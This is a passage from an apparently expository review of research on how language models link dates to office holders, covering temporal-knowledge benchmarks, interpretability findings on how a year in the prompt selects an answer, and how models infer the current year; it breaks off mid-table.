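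The answer for 2024 is one of these five. The model trained on text up to 2024 completes the list with Biden, as do the models for 2021, 2022 and 2023. He and colleagues count this as an error because Trump had won the election by the end of that year. But nearly all the text from 2024 would still have called Biden the president, and no model in the series had any text from Trump's second term. The test therefore can't show whether a model trained on text about Trump's return to office would put him on the list twice.

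The other eleven errors are all about the 2008 election. The models trained on text up to each year from 2010 to 2014 correctly give Obama, but the 2009 model and all ten models with cutoffs after 2014 give George W. Bush. Those ten had text from Obama's presidency, so a missing period can't explain their errors. They may have repeated the last name on the list, which would also produce "Joe Biden" for 2025. The models are small and were trained on 70 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of the training text of a Qwen model of similar size, so larger models may not make the same mistake. A cutoff keeps later years out of the training text but leaves all the earlier ones mixed together.

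### Matching a holder to the right dates

Three benchmarks from 2025 measured how accurately larger models connect facts with dates. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest were OpenAI's GPT-4o and open models with around 70 billion parameters. The scores are weak evidence of how well the frontier models of late 2026 would do, although the gap between easy and hard questions may have changed less than the scores.

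Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, kept the answer fixed and changed the date. For Obama, they would take the probability of "Barack Obama" after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" and compare it with the probability of the same name after "In 1998, who was the president of the USA?" The model wins the comparison if

P(Obama | 2011) > P(Obama | 1998)

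This comparison is easier in one way than an ordinary question, because Obama doesn't have to be the most probable answer for 2011. A model that gave him a probability of 20 percent for 2011 and 5 percent for 1998 would pass even if it ranked Bush first for both years.

The TimeStress dataset has 2,003 facts from Wikidata about well-known people and places. Each was true for more than three years and ended before 2021. The dataset excludes facts that were true in two separate periods, so it doesn't cover people who returned to an office. Each date is given as a year, a month or a day. A right date lies entirely inside the period and a wrong date entirely outside it, so the year of a handover counts as neither. The average fact has 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones. Comparing each right date with every wrong date of the same precision would give about 270 comparisons per fact.

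The researchers tested 18 models, consisting of nine base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with between 450 million and 70 billion parameters. The five most consistent got 78 to 87 percent of their comparisons right. But the best model, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, got every comparison right for only 11 percent of facts, and most of the others did so for no more than 3 percent. With years alone, Gemma reached 17 percent.

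The 11 percent figure means that for the other 89 percent of facts, at least one wrong date made the answer at least as likely as some right date did. It doesn't mean that Gemma 2 would name the wrong holder 89 percent of the time. A model that gets 267 of 270 comparisons right for a fact has placed it quite accurately but still fails this test.

How serious such a lapse is depends on how far away the wrong date lies. Khodja and colleagues measured distance in lengths of the period itself:

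α = (midpoint of the date − midpoint of the period) / length of the period

Obama's presidency lasted eight years and had its midpoint in January 2013, so a distance of 1 in the past is January 2005. On average across all facts and models, the probability of the answer was highest inside the true period and fell gradually on either side. This suggests that the models had learned roughly when each fact held. Most errors, but not all, were also close to the period. The next table covers facts for which a model won at least 95 percent of its comparisons. The middle column converts each distance into dates for Obama's presidency.

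| Distance from the midpoint | For Obama, dates before | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2005 | 19% |
| 2 or more | 1997 | 9% |
| 3 or more | 1989 | 6% |
| 4 or more | 1981 | 4% |

So even for facts that a model placed well, about one error in seventeen was as large as preferring a date before 1989 for Obama's presidency, which someone who knew when he was president would not do. Putting the question in a chat format raised the share of errors at a distance of 3 or more from 6 to 8 percent.

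On average, the models assigned a higher probability to years in which a fact began or ended than to years that were simply wrong. The researchers suggest that training text mentions a fact especially often around its start and end, as in coverage of a president's inauguration and departure.

Changing the precision of a date also caused errors. If a fact is true for the whole of 2011, it is true in May 2011 and on 5 May 2011. Yet when one of the five most consistent models scored perfectly on a fact at one level of precision, it failed to do so at another level 28 percent of the time. These failures were more common when the dates changed from years to months or days. Explaining in the prompt how years, months and days relate barely helped. Part of the problem was uncertainty about when the period began and ended, since the models were more consistent on dates far from that period.

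In TimeStress, accuracy went up with the number of alternative answers. This doesn't fit the averaging account, because if conflicting names blur a model's memory, subjects with many successive holders should be harder to place in time. Khodja and colleagues don't explain the result, but their scoring method may be part of the reason. When the date in the question is wrong for Obama, it is right for another president, and a model that knows that president will give Obama a lower probability. A subject with only one possible answer has no competing name to lower the probability on a wrong date.

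### Recall from one year to the next

TimeStress measures how strongly a model connects a date to a given name, but not which name the model would produce by itself. In *ChroKnowledge*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked models for the answer for each year from 2010 to 2023. They used about 8,300 facts from Wikidata that changed in that period and a similar number that could have changed but did not. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and asked each question with five different sets of worked examples. They counted an answer as fully correct only if the model got it right all five times.

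They then classified each fact by how the model's right and wrong answers were spread over the years. A fact was known if the model was right every year, unknown if it was never right, and cut off if it was right up to a certain year and wrong afterwards, or the reverse. A fact was partly known if the right and wrong years were mixed in any other way. For example, one model correctly placed the footballer Nana Akwasi Asare at FC Utrecht in 2010 and 2012, but put him at FC Groningen in 2011. A comparable mistake about the presidency would be naming Biden for 2022 and 2024 but Trump for 2023. A model can produce such a gap because it works out its answer for each year separately, whereas a database that stores terms as intervals would do so only if someone entered a false row.

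Accuracy generally fell in the last years covered by a model's training text, and it fell more steeply for facts that had changed than for those that had not. It also fell more when a model had to produce the name itself than when it chose from four options or judged a statement true or false. The models may have learned more about recent years than they could produce unaided. Some of the difference is luck, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time with four options and half the time on a true-or-false question.

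Park and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by adding answers for the neighbouring years to the prompt. For a question about Asare in 2011, the prompt would first state that he played for Utrecht in 2010 and 2012. This raised the share of known facts by an average of 2.8 percentage points among Wikidata facts whose answer had not changed, but by only 0.4 points among those whose answer had changed. The difference is unsurprising, because neighbouring years are good evidence in the middle of a term but have different answers on either side of a handover.

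### Exact days, whole terms and impossible dates

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares different kinds of office and ways of expressing time. Its questions cover heads of state, company positions, athletes' teams and other organizations, with answers checked up to the end of 2024. It counts only exact matches as correct.

Heads of state were by far the easiest. When a question gave the start and end of a term, the models averaged about 80 percent on countries, 56 on companies, 43 on athletes and 26 on organizations. The researchers attributed this to the amount of text about each. The US presidency is therefore an easy case, and a model that places every president correctly may still do badly on the chairs of a minor organization.

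Thirteen of the 15 models did better when the question gave a whole term than when it gave a single day within it. "Who was the CEO of Apple from 1 September 1997 to 23 August 2011?" contains two dates that often appear beside Steve Jobs's name, whereas 1 January 1998 is an ordinary day in the middle of his tenure. These scores are for all four domains together:

| Model | A single day | The whole term |
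|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.6 | 24.4 |

Questions can also give the time indirectly, for example by asking which team Kobe Bryant played for when George W. Bush was president. GPT-4o scored 75 percent on such questions, against 80 percent when an explicit date cue replaced the reference to an event. (The researchers left out "when Donald Trump was president" as ambiguous.) It did much worse when it had to calculate the date first. For example, given that Bush was president on 11 July 2007, who held the office 2,130 days later? That date is in May 2013, so the answer is Obama. GPT-4o got 45 percent of these questions right, against 72 percent when the day was given, so much of the loss must come from the arithmetic.

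Some dates have no office holder. Zhu and colleagues asked models about the US president in 1712, before the country existed, and about dates in 2050. The correct answer to both was "Unknown", which GPT-4o gave at least 98 percent of the time. Llama 3 8B gave it for 62 percent of the dates that were too early but only 2 percent of those in the future. Microsoft's Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern, answering "Unknown" for 22 percent of the early dates and 96 percent of the future ones. A model that maps dates to office holders also needs a way to represent "nobody", and it can learn to do this for one end of the timeline without the other.

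Finally, the researchers put an accurate paragraph about the wrong time before the question, such as a report of Trump's victory in November 2024 before a question about who was president in July 2007. GPT-4o's score fell from 72 to 57 percent and that of the older GPT-3.5 from 64 to 1 percent, while Llama 3.1 70B lost only six points. When the researchers removed the dates from the paragraph, the share of questions on which GPT-4o gave the paragraph's answer rose from 15 to 40 percent.

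## How a date in the question selects the office holder

When a model completes "In 2022, the president of the United States was", it produces the name at the last word, "was". Only attention moves information between tokens, so it must bring the year's influence there. Attention could carry the date directly from "2022" to "was", or it could first carry the date to "States", the last token of the subject, and change what the model recalls about the United States before that information moves on to "was". Three studies from 2025 and 2026 traced the date in different ways, and their results seem to conflict on whether the model's internal state at "States" depends on the year.

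### Attention heads that matter only for dated facts

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park and colleagues looked for parts of a model that it uses for dated facts and not for others. They treated the model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with edges wherever the output of one feeds into another. The score of an edge e for a year T is the amount that the right answer loses without it:

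S(e, T) = log P(right answer for T) − log P(right answer for T, with e removed)

Keeping only the edges that score above 0.1 leaves a small subnetwork called a circuit. Park and colleagues built circuits for facts about presidents, chief executives, athletes' teams and defence budgets in 1999, 2004 and 2009, and for undated facts, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, two heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 18, appeared in almost every circuit for dated facts and in none for undated ones. The researchers call these Temporal Heads. They also found one such head in Qwen 1.5 and one in Phi-3 mini, a smaller Microsoft model.

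The heads also appeared, though more weakly, when the prompt contained "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" instead of "In 2004". They were absent from the circuits for Roman numerals and for the number of sides of a shape, so they don't simply respond to numbers.

The circuits were only rough copies of the models. On a scale where 100 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, those for dated facts averaged 55 in Llama 2 and 41 in Qwen. Ablation is a more direct test. The researchers switched off the Temporal Heads and measured the probability of the right answer among a fixed list of candidates, such as everyone who had been president of the country in the period:

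| Model | Dated facts | Presidents only | Undated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 80.7% → 75.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 57.2% → 49.4% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 72.1% → 69.6% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

Without these heads, the models did worse on dated facts and hardly changed on undated ones, which is good evidence that the heads specialize in time. But they can't be the only way for a date to reach the answer, because Llama 2 still gave the right president 76 percent of the probability without them. The effect also varies widely between subjects. Phi-3 has the biggest average drop in the table, but nearly all of it comes from defence budgets, where its score fell from 73.7 to 11.5 percent. Without that category, its average would fall only from 29.1 to 28.4 percent. Nearly half of Llama 2's drop comes from questions about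 the highest-grossing film of each year.

In Park and colleagues' year-by-year plot for South Korea, wrong names gained the most probability around 2002–03 and 2007–08, when the presidency passed from Kim Dae-jung to Roh Moo-hyun and then to Lee Myung-bak. A model that represents the dates of a term only approximately would make most of its mistakes near these handovers. Some of the rise may also come from the questions, since both handovers took place in February, so "In 2003" has two right answers.

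The researchers also tried strengthening the heads. Llama 2 had named Vladimir Putin as Russia's president in 2009, although Dmitry Medvedev held the office from 2008 to 2012, between Putin's two periods in it. They recorded a head's activation at the year in prompts such as "In 2009, the name of president of South Korea was" and added it at the year in the prompt about Russia:

new activation = old activation + λ × recorded activation, with λ = 1, 3 or 6

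The answer changed to Medvedev. Of all the heads tried, the one in layer 18 worked most often. The recorded activation can't have supplied Medvedev's name, since it came from prompts about other countries. It may have added no new information at all. A head's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if both prompts open with "In 2009", the activation at the year is the same in both. Adding it then makes the existing date signal two, four or seven times as strong. If so, the model already connected Medvedev with 2009 but gave the date too little weight. The method also worked in Qwen but had almost no effect in Phi-3.

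Adding a date signal to a model's activations can change which office holder it names, even when the question mentions no year. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) added vectors for 2022 to a Llama model. The model then named Fumio Kishida, who held the office in 2022, as Japan's current prime minister.

Some models may not have Temporal Heads. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, repeated the search on three newer models. They found Temporal Heads in layers 0, 2 and 7 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, but none in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B.

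They then examined the MLPs using transcoders. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP, trained to produce the same output with only a few units active at a time, which makes each unit easier to interpret. In Gemma, 31 of these units responded to years in general, for example to any year beginning with "20", and about 40 more responded to each particular year. Some units in layer 14 responded to people, places and events from a certain period even when the text gave no date.

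Reversing the 31 general units cut Gemma's score on questions about 2022 from 0.92 to 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match with the expected answer. Reversing 31 random units cut it only to 0.81. Without the general units, the model favoured the answer it would give if asked who had "recently" won a prize or held a post. Amplifying the units for a particular year did much less to move the model to that year's answer. So even where specialized heads are hard to find, the date's effect on the answer may depend on identifiable parts of the MLPs.

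### Tracing the subject and the date separately

The loss of probability when a head is ablated doesn't show whether the head was carrying the date to "States", to "was" or to both. Adding noise to the subject and the date in separate runs can distinguish these cases. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM Edit*, a paper mainly about a new method of editing models. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on just over 500 dated facts that it answered correctly. As Meng and colleagues had done with the Space Needle, they restored a single state and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered.

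When noise was added to the subject, restoring the output of the layer 4 MLP at the subject's last token had the largest effect, raising the probability of the right answer by 55 percentage points. The MLPs in layers 4 to 8 at that token had the largest effects overall, which matches the earlier work on undated facts.

When the noise was on the date, restoring the same MLP outputs had almost no effect. The date mattered at the final token, where attention began to carry information about the date around layer 5 and carried it most strongly in layers 10 to 15. Restoring the attention output in layer 10 recovered 36 points. Information about the subject reached the final token slightly later, at about layer 16.

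The researchers also compared the states for the same subject under an old and a new date. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At the subject's last token, the similarity stayed at 0.97 or above in layers 4 to 8. At the final token, it rose to about 0.82 in the middle layers and then fell to about 0.70 in the upper ones.

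Huang and colleagues conclude that recall has two stages. First, the early MLPs retrieve information about the subject that is the same for every date. When this information reaches the final token, it makes the states for two different dates more alike. The date information, which reached the final token earlier, then makes the states less alike and selects the answer. For the presidency, the state at "States" would be nearly the same for 2018 and 2022, and the model would choose between Trump and Biden at "was".

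Another of their experiments complicates the claim that the date acts late, because the final token needed to read the date early, even if the date affected the answer later. They blocked attention from the final token to the date in a model they had already edited, and counted how often it gave both the old and the new answer, each for the right date. Blocking layers 2 to 8 cut this from 74 to 23 percent. Blocking layers 9 to 15, where attention carried the most information about the date, made no difference, and blocking layers 16 to 31 lowered it by only one percentage point.

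### Two routes from the year to the answer

Niwa and colleagues measured how much each of the two paths contributed in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. The questions came from TempLAMA and had the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Each question followed five worked examples on other subjects, relations and years.

They first stopped one part of the prompt at a time from attending to the year. Blocking the subject's attention to the year in early to middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer. Blocking the final token's attention mattered from the middle layers onward. Blocking attention from the other relation words, such as "played", had little effect.

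They then copied the state at the subject's last token from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. This raised the score of the first year's answer and lowered the second's, while the scores of answers for other years changed little. For a prompt about the presidency, copying the state at "States" from the 2022 prompt into the 2018 one should raise Biden's score, lower Trump's and change Obama's little.

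Most of the change in the subject's state was specific to that subject rather than a general signal for the year. The subject's own state recovered 24 to 38 percent of the gap between the two answers. When the researchers instead added the difference between the two years, averaged over other subjects, it recovered at most 10 percent.

Attention can also carry the year directly to the final token. When Niwa and colleagues transferred only that signal between prompts, they recovered 37 to 49 percent of the gap. When they held the MLPs at the final token fixed, the recovery fell to 1 percent or less. So the MLPs at "was" have to turn the signal from "2022" into a preference for Biden, and in these models they did so mainly in the upper layers.

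Each path could work without the other, or they could be steps in one process that needs both. To find out, the researchers measured the correct answer's lead over the answer for another year, using the model's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. They first blocked every later token from reading the year, then let the subject read it, then the final token, then both. Each gain G is the increase in the lead compared with blocking every token. If the two routes contribute independently, then

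G(subject) + G(final token) = G(both)

Suppose Biden's lead over Trump rises by 2 when only "States" can attend to the year, and by 1 when only "was" can. If the two routes are independent, the lead should rise by 3 when both tokens can attend to the year. The rise would be less than 3 if either route were enough on its own, and more than 3 if each route worked only with the other.

The sum of the two routes' separate gains was within 5 percent of their combined gain in three models and 7 percent below it in the DeepSeek model. The sum was also close for most individual prompts. Both routes helped in 73 to 82 percent of the prompts where at least one did, but ignoring small gains lowered this to between 42 and 66 percent. Weakening the subject route did not strengthen the other. Together, the two routes accounted for 69 to 90 percent of the date's effect in the unaltered models, and the rest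 depended on other tokens with access to the year.

The balance depended on the relation. The table gives the range over the four models for the two relations that Niwa and colleagues compared most closely:

| Measure | Position held | Sports team |
|---|---|---|
| Subject route's share of the two gains | 64–75% | 20–46% |
| Recovery from copying the subject's state | 59–77% | 29–50% |
| Recovery from transferring the date signal to the final token | 16–23% | 43–68% |

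By three different measurements, the subject route matters more for positions and the direct route matters more for teams. Ownership leaned towards the direct route, while employers were split about evenly between the two. The researchers don't know why the relations differ.

The figures for "position held" may not apply to a question about who was president. These prompts name a person and the answer is a post, as in "In 2014, Joe Biden held the position of", which should end with "vice president". In a question about the president, the country is given and the answer is a person. Niwa and colleagues therefore measured something closer to the inverse of the function h. Their results suggest that both routes contribute to the answer for "In 2022, the president of the United States was", but don't establish the proportions.

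### Whether the subject's state carries the date

Huang and colleagues describe subject retrieval as "time-agnostic", while Niwa and colleagues find that the subject's state helps select the answer for a particular year. Park and colleagues had already taken the second view after tracing the prompt "In 1999, Lionel Messi was a member of sports team" in Llama 2. They concluded that the model treats a subject and a year almost as one entity.

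| Study | Model | What the researchers did at the subject | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Restored states after adding noise | About 10–20 | Large effect |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Compared states, restored MLP outputs | 4–8 | States nearly identical, almost no effect of the date |
| Niwa and colleagues | Four models of 7–8 billion parameters | Replaced the whole state | All, one at a time | Selects the answer, most strongly in the middle layers |

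The Messi example is the weakest evidence of the three. Adding noise to his name removes information about him along with any date information in the subject's state. Restoring that state brings both back, so the recovery doesn't show how much the date contributed.

Differences between the models don't explain why the other two studies disagree, since Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same architecture and the subject route also appeared in Qwen and Ministral. The choice of facts doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. Most of the facts in Huang and colleagues' dataset are about employers and positions held, and for both relations Niwa and colleagues attributed about half or more of the two routes' effect to the subject.

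The choice of layers explains more of the difference between the two findings. The cosine of at least 0.97 is for layers 4 to 8 of a 32-layer model, whereas copying the subject's state worked best in the middle layers. Much of the information about the year could reach "States" after layer 8, in which case both findings would be correct for the layers they cover.

The interventions also differed. Huang and colleagues restored an MLP's output after adding noise to the date, but left the noisy attention output in place. Niwa and colleagues replaced the whole running state, including everything that attention had added up to that layer. MLPs don't move information between tokens, so the year in "2022" can reach "States" only through attention. The date could therefore have little effect through the early MLP outputs and still have a considerable effect through the full state.

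Even within layers 4 to 8, a cosine of 0.97 leaves room for the date. If two vectors have the same length, the size of the difference between them is

|u − v| = |u| × √(2(1 − cosine))

With a cosine of 0.97, the difference is about 24 percent of the length of either vector. And a much smaller difference could still decide the answer. Imagine that the state at "States" consisted of only two numbers, a large one for the country and a small one for the date:

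2022: (10, 1)

2018: (10, −1)

The cosine of these vectors is 0.98, because the first number is the same in both. But if a later layer ignores the first number and multiplies the second by 3, it gets 3 for 2022 and −3 for 2018, which could be enough to favour Biden for 2022 and Trump for 2018. The same reasoning applies to real states, which have thousands of numbers. Cosine similarity measures how much of the whole state changes, while the answer depends on how strongly later layers respond to the part that changes. Copying a state from one run to another tests that response directly, so Niwa and colleagues' result is better evidence on this point.

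Attention probably carries the year into the subject's state as a small change, which later layers amplify. If so, "time-agnostic" fairly describes what the early MLPs contribute, but it is too strong for the subject's state as a whole.

One remaining disagreement is about which layers the final token has to read the year in. In their blocking experiment, Huang and colleagues found that layers 2 to 8 were critical, whereas Niwa and colleagues found little effect in the earliest layers and a larger one from the middle onward. Huang and colleagues used an edited model and invented changes to facts such as a person's occupation, with date cues like "Prior to 2027", so the edit or the wording could have changed where the model needs the date. Running the same test on an unedited model with ordinary years would help settle the disagreement.

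### Why ablating time-sensitive heads changes so few answers

Niwa and colleagues also ablated attention heads, with a result that seems to contradict the work on Temporal Heads. They looked at how much attention each head paid from the final token to the subject. Some heads changed this attention most when the relation changed, for example from "played for" to "was attending". Others changed it most when the year changed. The researchers removed what each group carried from the subject to the final token and counted how often the model's top answer changed:

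| Heads | Prompts with a changed answer |
|---|---|
| Sensitive to the relation | 52–67% |
| Sensitive to the year | 2–5% |
| Random comparison | 8–12% |

Removing the time-sensitive heads did less damage than removing random ones. This makes sense if the subject's state already carries the date. The same head can then attend equally to "States" in both prompts and still retrieve Trump's name for 2018 and Biden's for 2022, because the state it reads is different. The test counts a head as time-sensitive only if its attention to the subject changes with the year, so it would miss this head even though the head carries information about the year.

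The ablation also removed only what these heads carried from the subject to the final token. The year could still reach the final token directly, and any head that had helped carry the year to the subject could still do so. Park and colleagues switched off a head's entire output, which would interrupt both. Part of the gap between the time-sensitive heads and the random heads may come from how the researchers chose the random ones. They matched them to the relation-sensitive heads by the size of their contribution, so the random heads may have carried more from the subject than the time-sensitive heads did.

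The two studies also measured different things. Without its Temporal Heads, Llama 2's probability for the right president fell from 81 to 76 percent, but that name was still the top answer, so Niwa and colleagues' measure would have shown no change. Neither experiment supports the idea that a few heads hold the date on their own, and both are compatible with many components each contributing a little.

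### Word order, wording and the choice of questions

The subject route works only when the year comes before the subject. In "The president of the United States in 2022 was", the state at "States" can't contain the year, so the date has to act at later tokens. Niwa and colleagues kept the year at the start of every prompt, partly because moving it in English often produces an unusual sentence, so they couldn't measure how the direct route changes when the subject route is unavailable. Govindan and colleagues put the date at the end of their questions. Reversing the 31 general units in Gemma did about as much damage as it had with the date first, which suggests that the model uses much of the same machinery for both word orders.

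All the tests were in English, and nearly all gave the date as a plain year. Park and colleagues' prompt about the Athens Olympics is an exception, but there is little evidence on how a model handles a phrase like "during the pandemic" or an exact day such as 20 January 2021. The models were also small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The experiments examined immediate answers, but many current models write out their reasoning first, which would let them list the presidents and their dates before choosing one.

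The selection of questions matters more for understanding mistakes. Huang and colleagues kept only facts that the model answered correctly. Niwa and colleagues required the model to answer correctly for at least two years with different answers, and they left out years with more than one right answer, which removes many handover years. This suits a study of how a date produces the right answer, but it reveals little about why a model names Trump for 2022. The date might never have reached the final token, or it might have reached it but had too little effect, as seems to have happened for Medvedev. TempLAMA also ends in 2020, so none of Niwa and colleagues' prompts could test whether a model distinguishes Trump's two terms.

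The two routes also can't simply be extended to questions without a date, because these have no year for the subject or the final token to read. The model has to assume one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that the model uses different mechanisms to infer the current year from verb tense and to state it when asked.

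## What a model answers when the question gives no date

An undated question is about h(now), the current holder, so a model has to assume a present date and choose the holder for that date. Suppose a model's training text ends in mid-2022, and it answers "Trump" to "Who is the president of the United States?" It may never have learned about Biden's inauguration. It may have learned about the inauguration but assumed an earlier year, such as 2019. Or it may have assumed 2022 and still given Trump's name a higher probability than Biden's.

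### The year implied by verbs and the year a model states

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* measures the assumed present in two ways. One uses prompts such as "In 1960 there". If the model continues with "was", it is treating 1960 as past. Van Adrichem and colleagues add up the probabilities of "was" and "were", do the same for "is", "are" and "will", and look for the year where the balance tips:

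tense year = the earliest y for which P(was, were | "In y there") < P(is, are, will | "In y there")

The researchers count present and future verbs together because "In 2025 there is" can also introduce something planned. For the other measure, the stated year, they ask for the current year in ten ways, some direct and some indirect ("Write a story, starting with the current year"), and average the answers.

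The tense year comes from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, it differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. The researchers could check the reason in OLMo2, a family of models whose training text the Allen Institute for AI publishes. They counted the verbs that followed "In [year] there" in samples of that text. Present and future verbs began to outnumber past ones at 2020 in the first stage of pretraining and at 2024 in a smaller second stage. The tense years of the two models they studied also moved later, from 2021 and 2022 to 2023 and 2024.

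The model starts to give a consistent year only during supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example instructions and replies. Before this stage, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2's answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards it answered all ten with 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without any example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model answered 2021 every time. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent, but the dates in the examples affected which year the model gave. Adding 200 to every year in the examples changed the answer to 2223.

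### Changing one year without the other

In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2, the tense year depends on a process much like recalling a capital city. The year is the subject, and the model retrieves "past" or "not past" as its attribute. In layers 4 to 22, a single direction in the residual stream at the year's last token carries this attribute. Replacing the value along that direction with the value from another year usually changed the verb to match that other year. Knocking out parts of the model had the largest effect at the year in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

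The researchers found no comparable process for the stated year. The tokens and layers that mattered for "What is the current year?" differed from those for "Date today:". Often the first token of the prompt mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time. These knockouts measured only the first three digits of the year, such as "202", so they can't show how a model chooses between 2022 and 2023.

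If the two years depend on different processes, a change to one need not affect the other. The researchers tested this on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2, using target years between 1900 and 2250:

| Change to the model or prompt | Target years | Stated year | Tense year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The current year is …" in the system prompt | 351 | Correct for 94.6% | Correct for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years | 8 | Within one year for all 8 | Correct for 1 |
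| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 8 | Correct for all 8 | Stayed at 2020–2023 |
| Weight edit aimed at the tense year | 8 | Stayed at 2022–2023 | Within six years for all 8 |

The system prompt is the text a developer places before the user's question. The 94.6 percent is for a version of the model fine-tuned with such a prompt, while one fine-tuned without it was right for 50.7 percent. The 1.7 percent is six target years out of 351. All six must have been between 2019 and 2030, because the tense year was always in that range.

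Fine-tuning moved the year implied by the model's verb tenses a little further. That year matched the target exactly for 2029 and was within a year of it for 2041, but it was 2022 when the target was 2223. Among nine newer models, three versions of Qwen 3.5 always stated the year given in the system prompt when asked, but their verb tenses often implied a different year. The tenses matched the prompt for 53 percent of target years in the largest version, which has 27 billion parameters, and for about 1 percent in the other two.

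### From a year to a name

None of these changes was tested on the name of an office holder. But van Adrichem and colleagues asked the original OLMo2 models for the latest instance of 18 recurring facts, including ones about prime ministers, Nobel laureates and Olympic host cities. One prompt was "The most recently inaugurated President of the United States is". The training text ran to December 2023, so the right answer was Biden.

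Before fine-tuning, the models gave the current answer to 4 percent of the prompts, a real but older answer to 81 percent, and an invalid answer to the rest. Their tense years were 2023 and 2024, so an outdated sense of the present can't fully explain their outdated answers. After fine-tuning, they refused to answer 54 percent of the prompts.

Many of the older answers may come from missing knowledge. The models were small, and the latest laureate in a given field may appear in only a few months of their training text. An outdated answer doesn't show whether the model has stored the newer name.

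### Telling a wrong choice from missing knowledge

Hossain and colleagues looked for cases in which the newer name is there but loses. They call this parametric temporal conflict and define it by two inequalities:

P(older holder | question) > P(newer holder | question)

P(newer holder | question with a date) ≫ P(older holder | question with a date)

The undated question has the form "Who is the head of state of France?" The dated question has the form "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?" and uses a date from the newer holder's term. The definition uses the words "much greater", but the researchers count any lead for the newer holder in the dated question.

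Longer names have more tokens and therefore usually a lower probability. To make names comparable, the researchers average the log-probability over the tokens of each name. To filter out cases where the model doesn't know the newer holder, they require that name's average in the dated question to be at least −3, which is about 5 percent per token.

The following example shows how this works for the 2021 handover from Trump to Biden. The numbers are invented, and all three models have training text that ends in 2022.

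| Model | Trump, no date | Biden, no date | Trump, "As of 2022" | Biden, "As of 2022" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | −1.6 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| B | −1.2 | −4.5 | −3.9 | −3.6 |
| C | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

All three models rank Trump above Biden when the question has no date. Model A has a conflict in the researchers' sense, because it ranks Biden first when the question specifies 2022, and his score of −0.7 passes the filter. Model B also ranks Biden first for 2022, but his score of −3.6 is below the cutoff of −3, so the researchers would classify his presidency as missing from the model's memory. Model C passes the filter with a score of −1.4 but has no conflict, because it ranks Trump first even for 2022. All three models would get the same result on a test that used only the undated question.

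The filter is fairly lenient for famous names. Once a model has produced "Joe" in an answer about the presidency, "Biden" is nearly certain, with a log-probability close to 0. "Joe" itself could then have a log-probability of −6, a probability of about 0.25 percent, and the average for the name would still be −3. Passing the filter shows that a model has some trace of the newer holder, but not that it has learned when that person took office.

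### How often the newer holder is there but loses

The researchers applied this test to the 8,746 Wikidata handovers in their benchmark and to four models without instruction training:

| Model | Older holder ahead without a date | Date puts the newer holder ahead | Records that pass the filter | Conflicts among those records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
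| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.4% | 3.6% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 6.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 7.3% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

The first two percentage columns are shares of all 8,746 records. The second of these columns counts only records in which the older holder was ahead when the question gave no date.

A model that guessed at random between the two names would favour the older one half the time, so 53 or 54 percent is at most a slight lean. Conflict also explains few of these cases. When the older holder was ahead, adding a date in the newer holder's term reversed the order in only 5 to 14 percent of records (the second column divided by the first). Many of the records where the order didn't change are about little-known mayors, chairpersons and coaches, and the model may have had only a weak memory of either name.

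Adding a date could also make an answer worse. In the dated questions, the newer holder was ahead in 47.5 to 50.5 percent of all records, a smaller gain than the second column alone would produce. The difference implies that the date moved another 1.6 to 2.8 percent of records from the newer holder to the older one.

Conflicts were most common for heads of state, occurring in 23.5 percent of those 183 records in Llama. A conflict can occur only if the model has stored both names, which is more likely for a president than for the chair of a small organization. Good knowledge of an office's history can therefore make this error more likely, even though models usually answer questions about heads of state more accurately than questions about other offices.

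### Bringing the newer holder out

Hossain and colleagues then tried several ways of reversing the order in the conflict cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the newer holder came out ahead:

| Model | Year before the question | Request for the current fact | Activation patching | Steering direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
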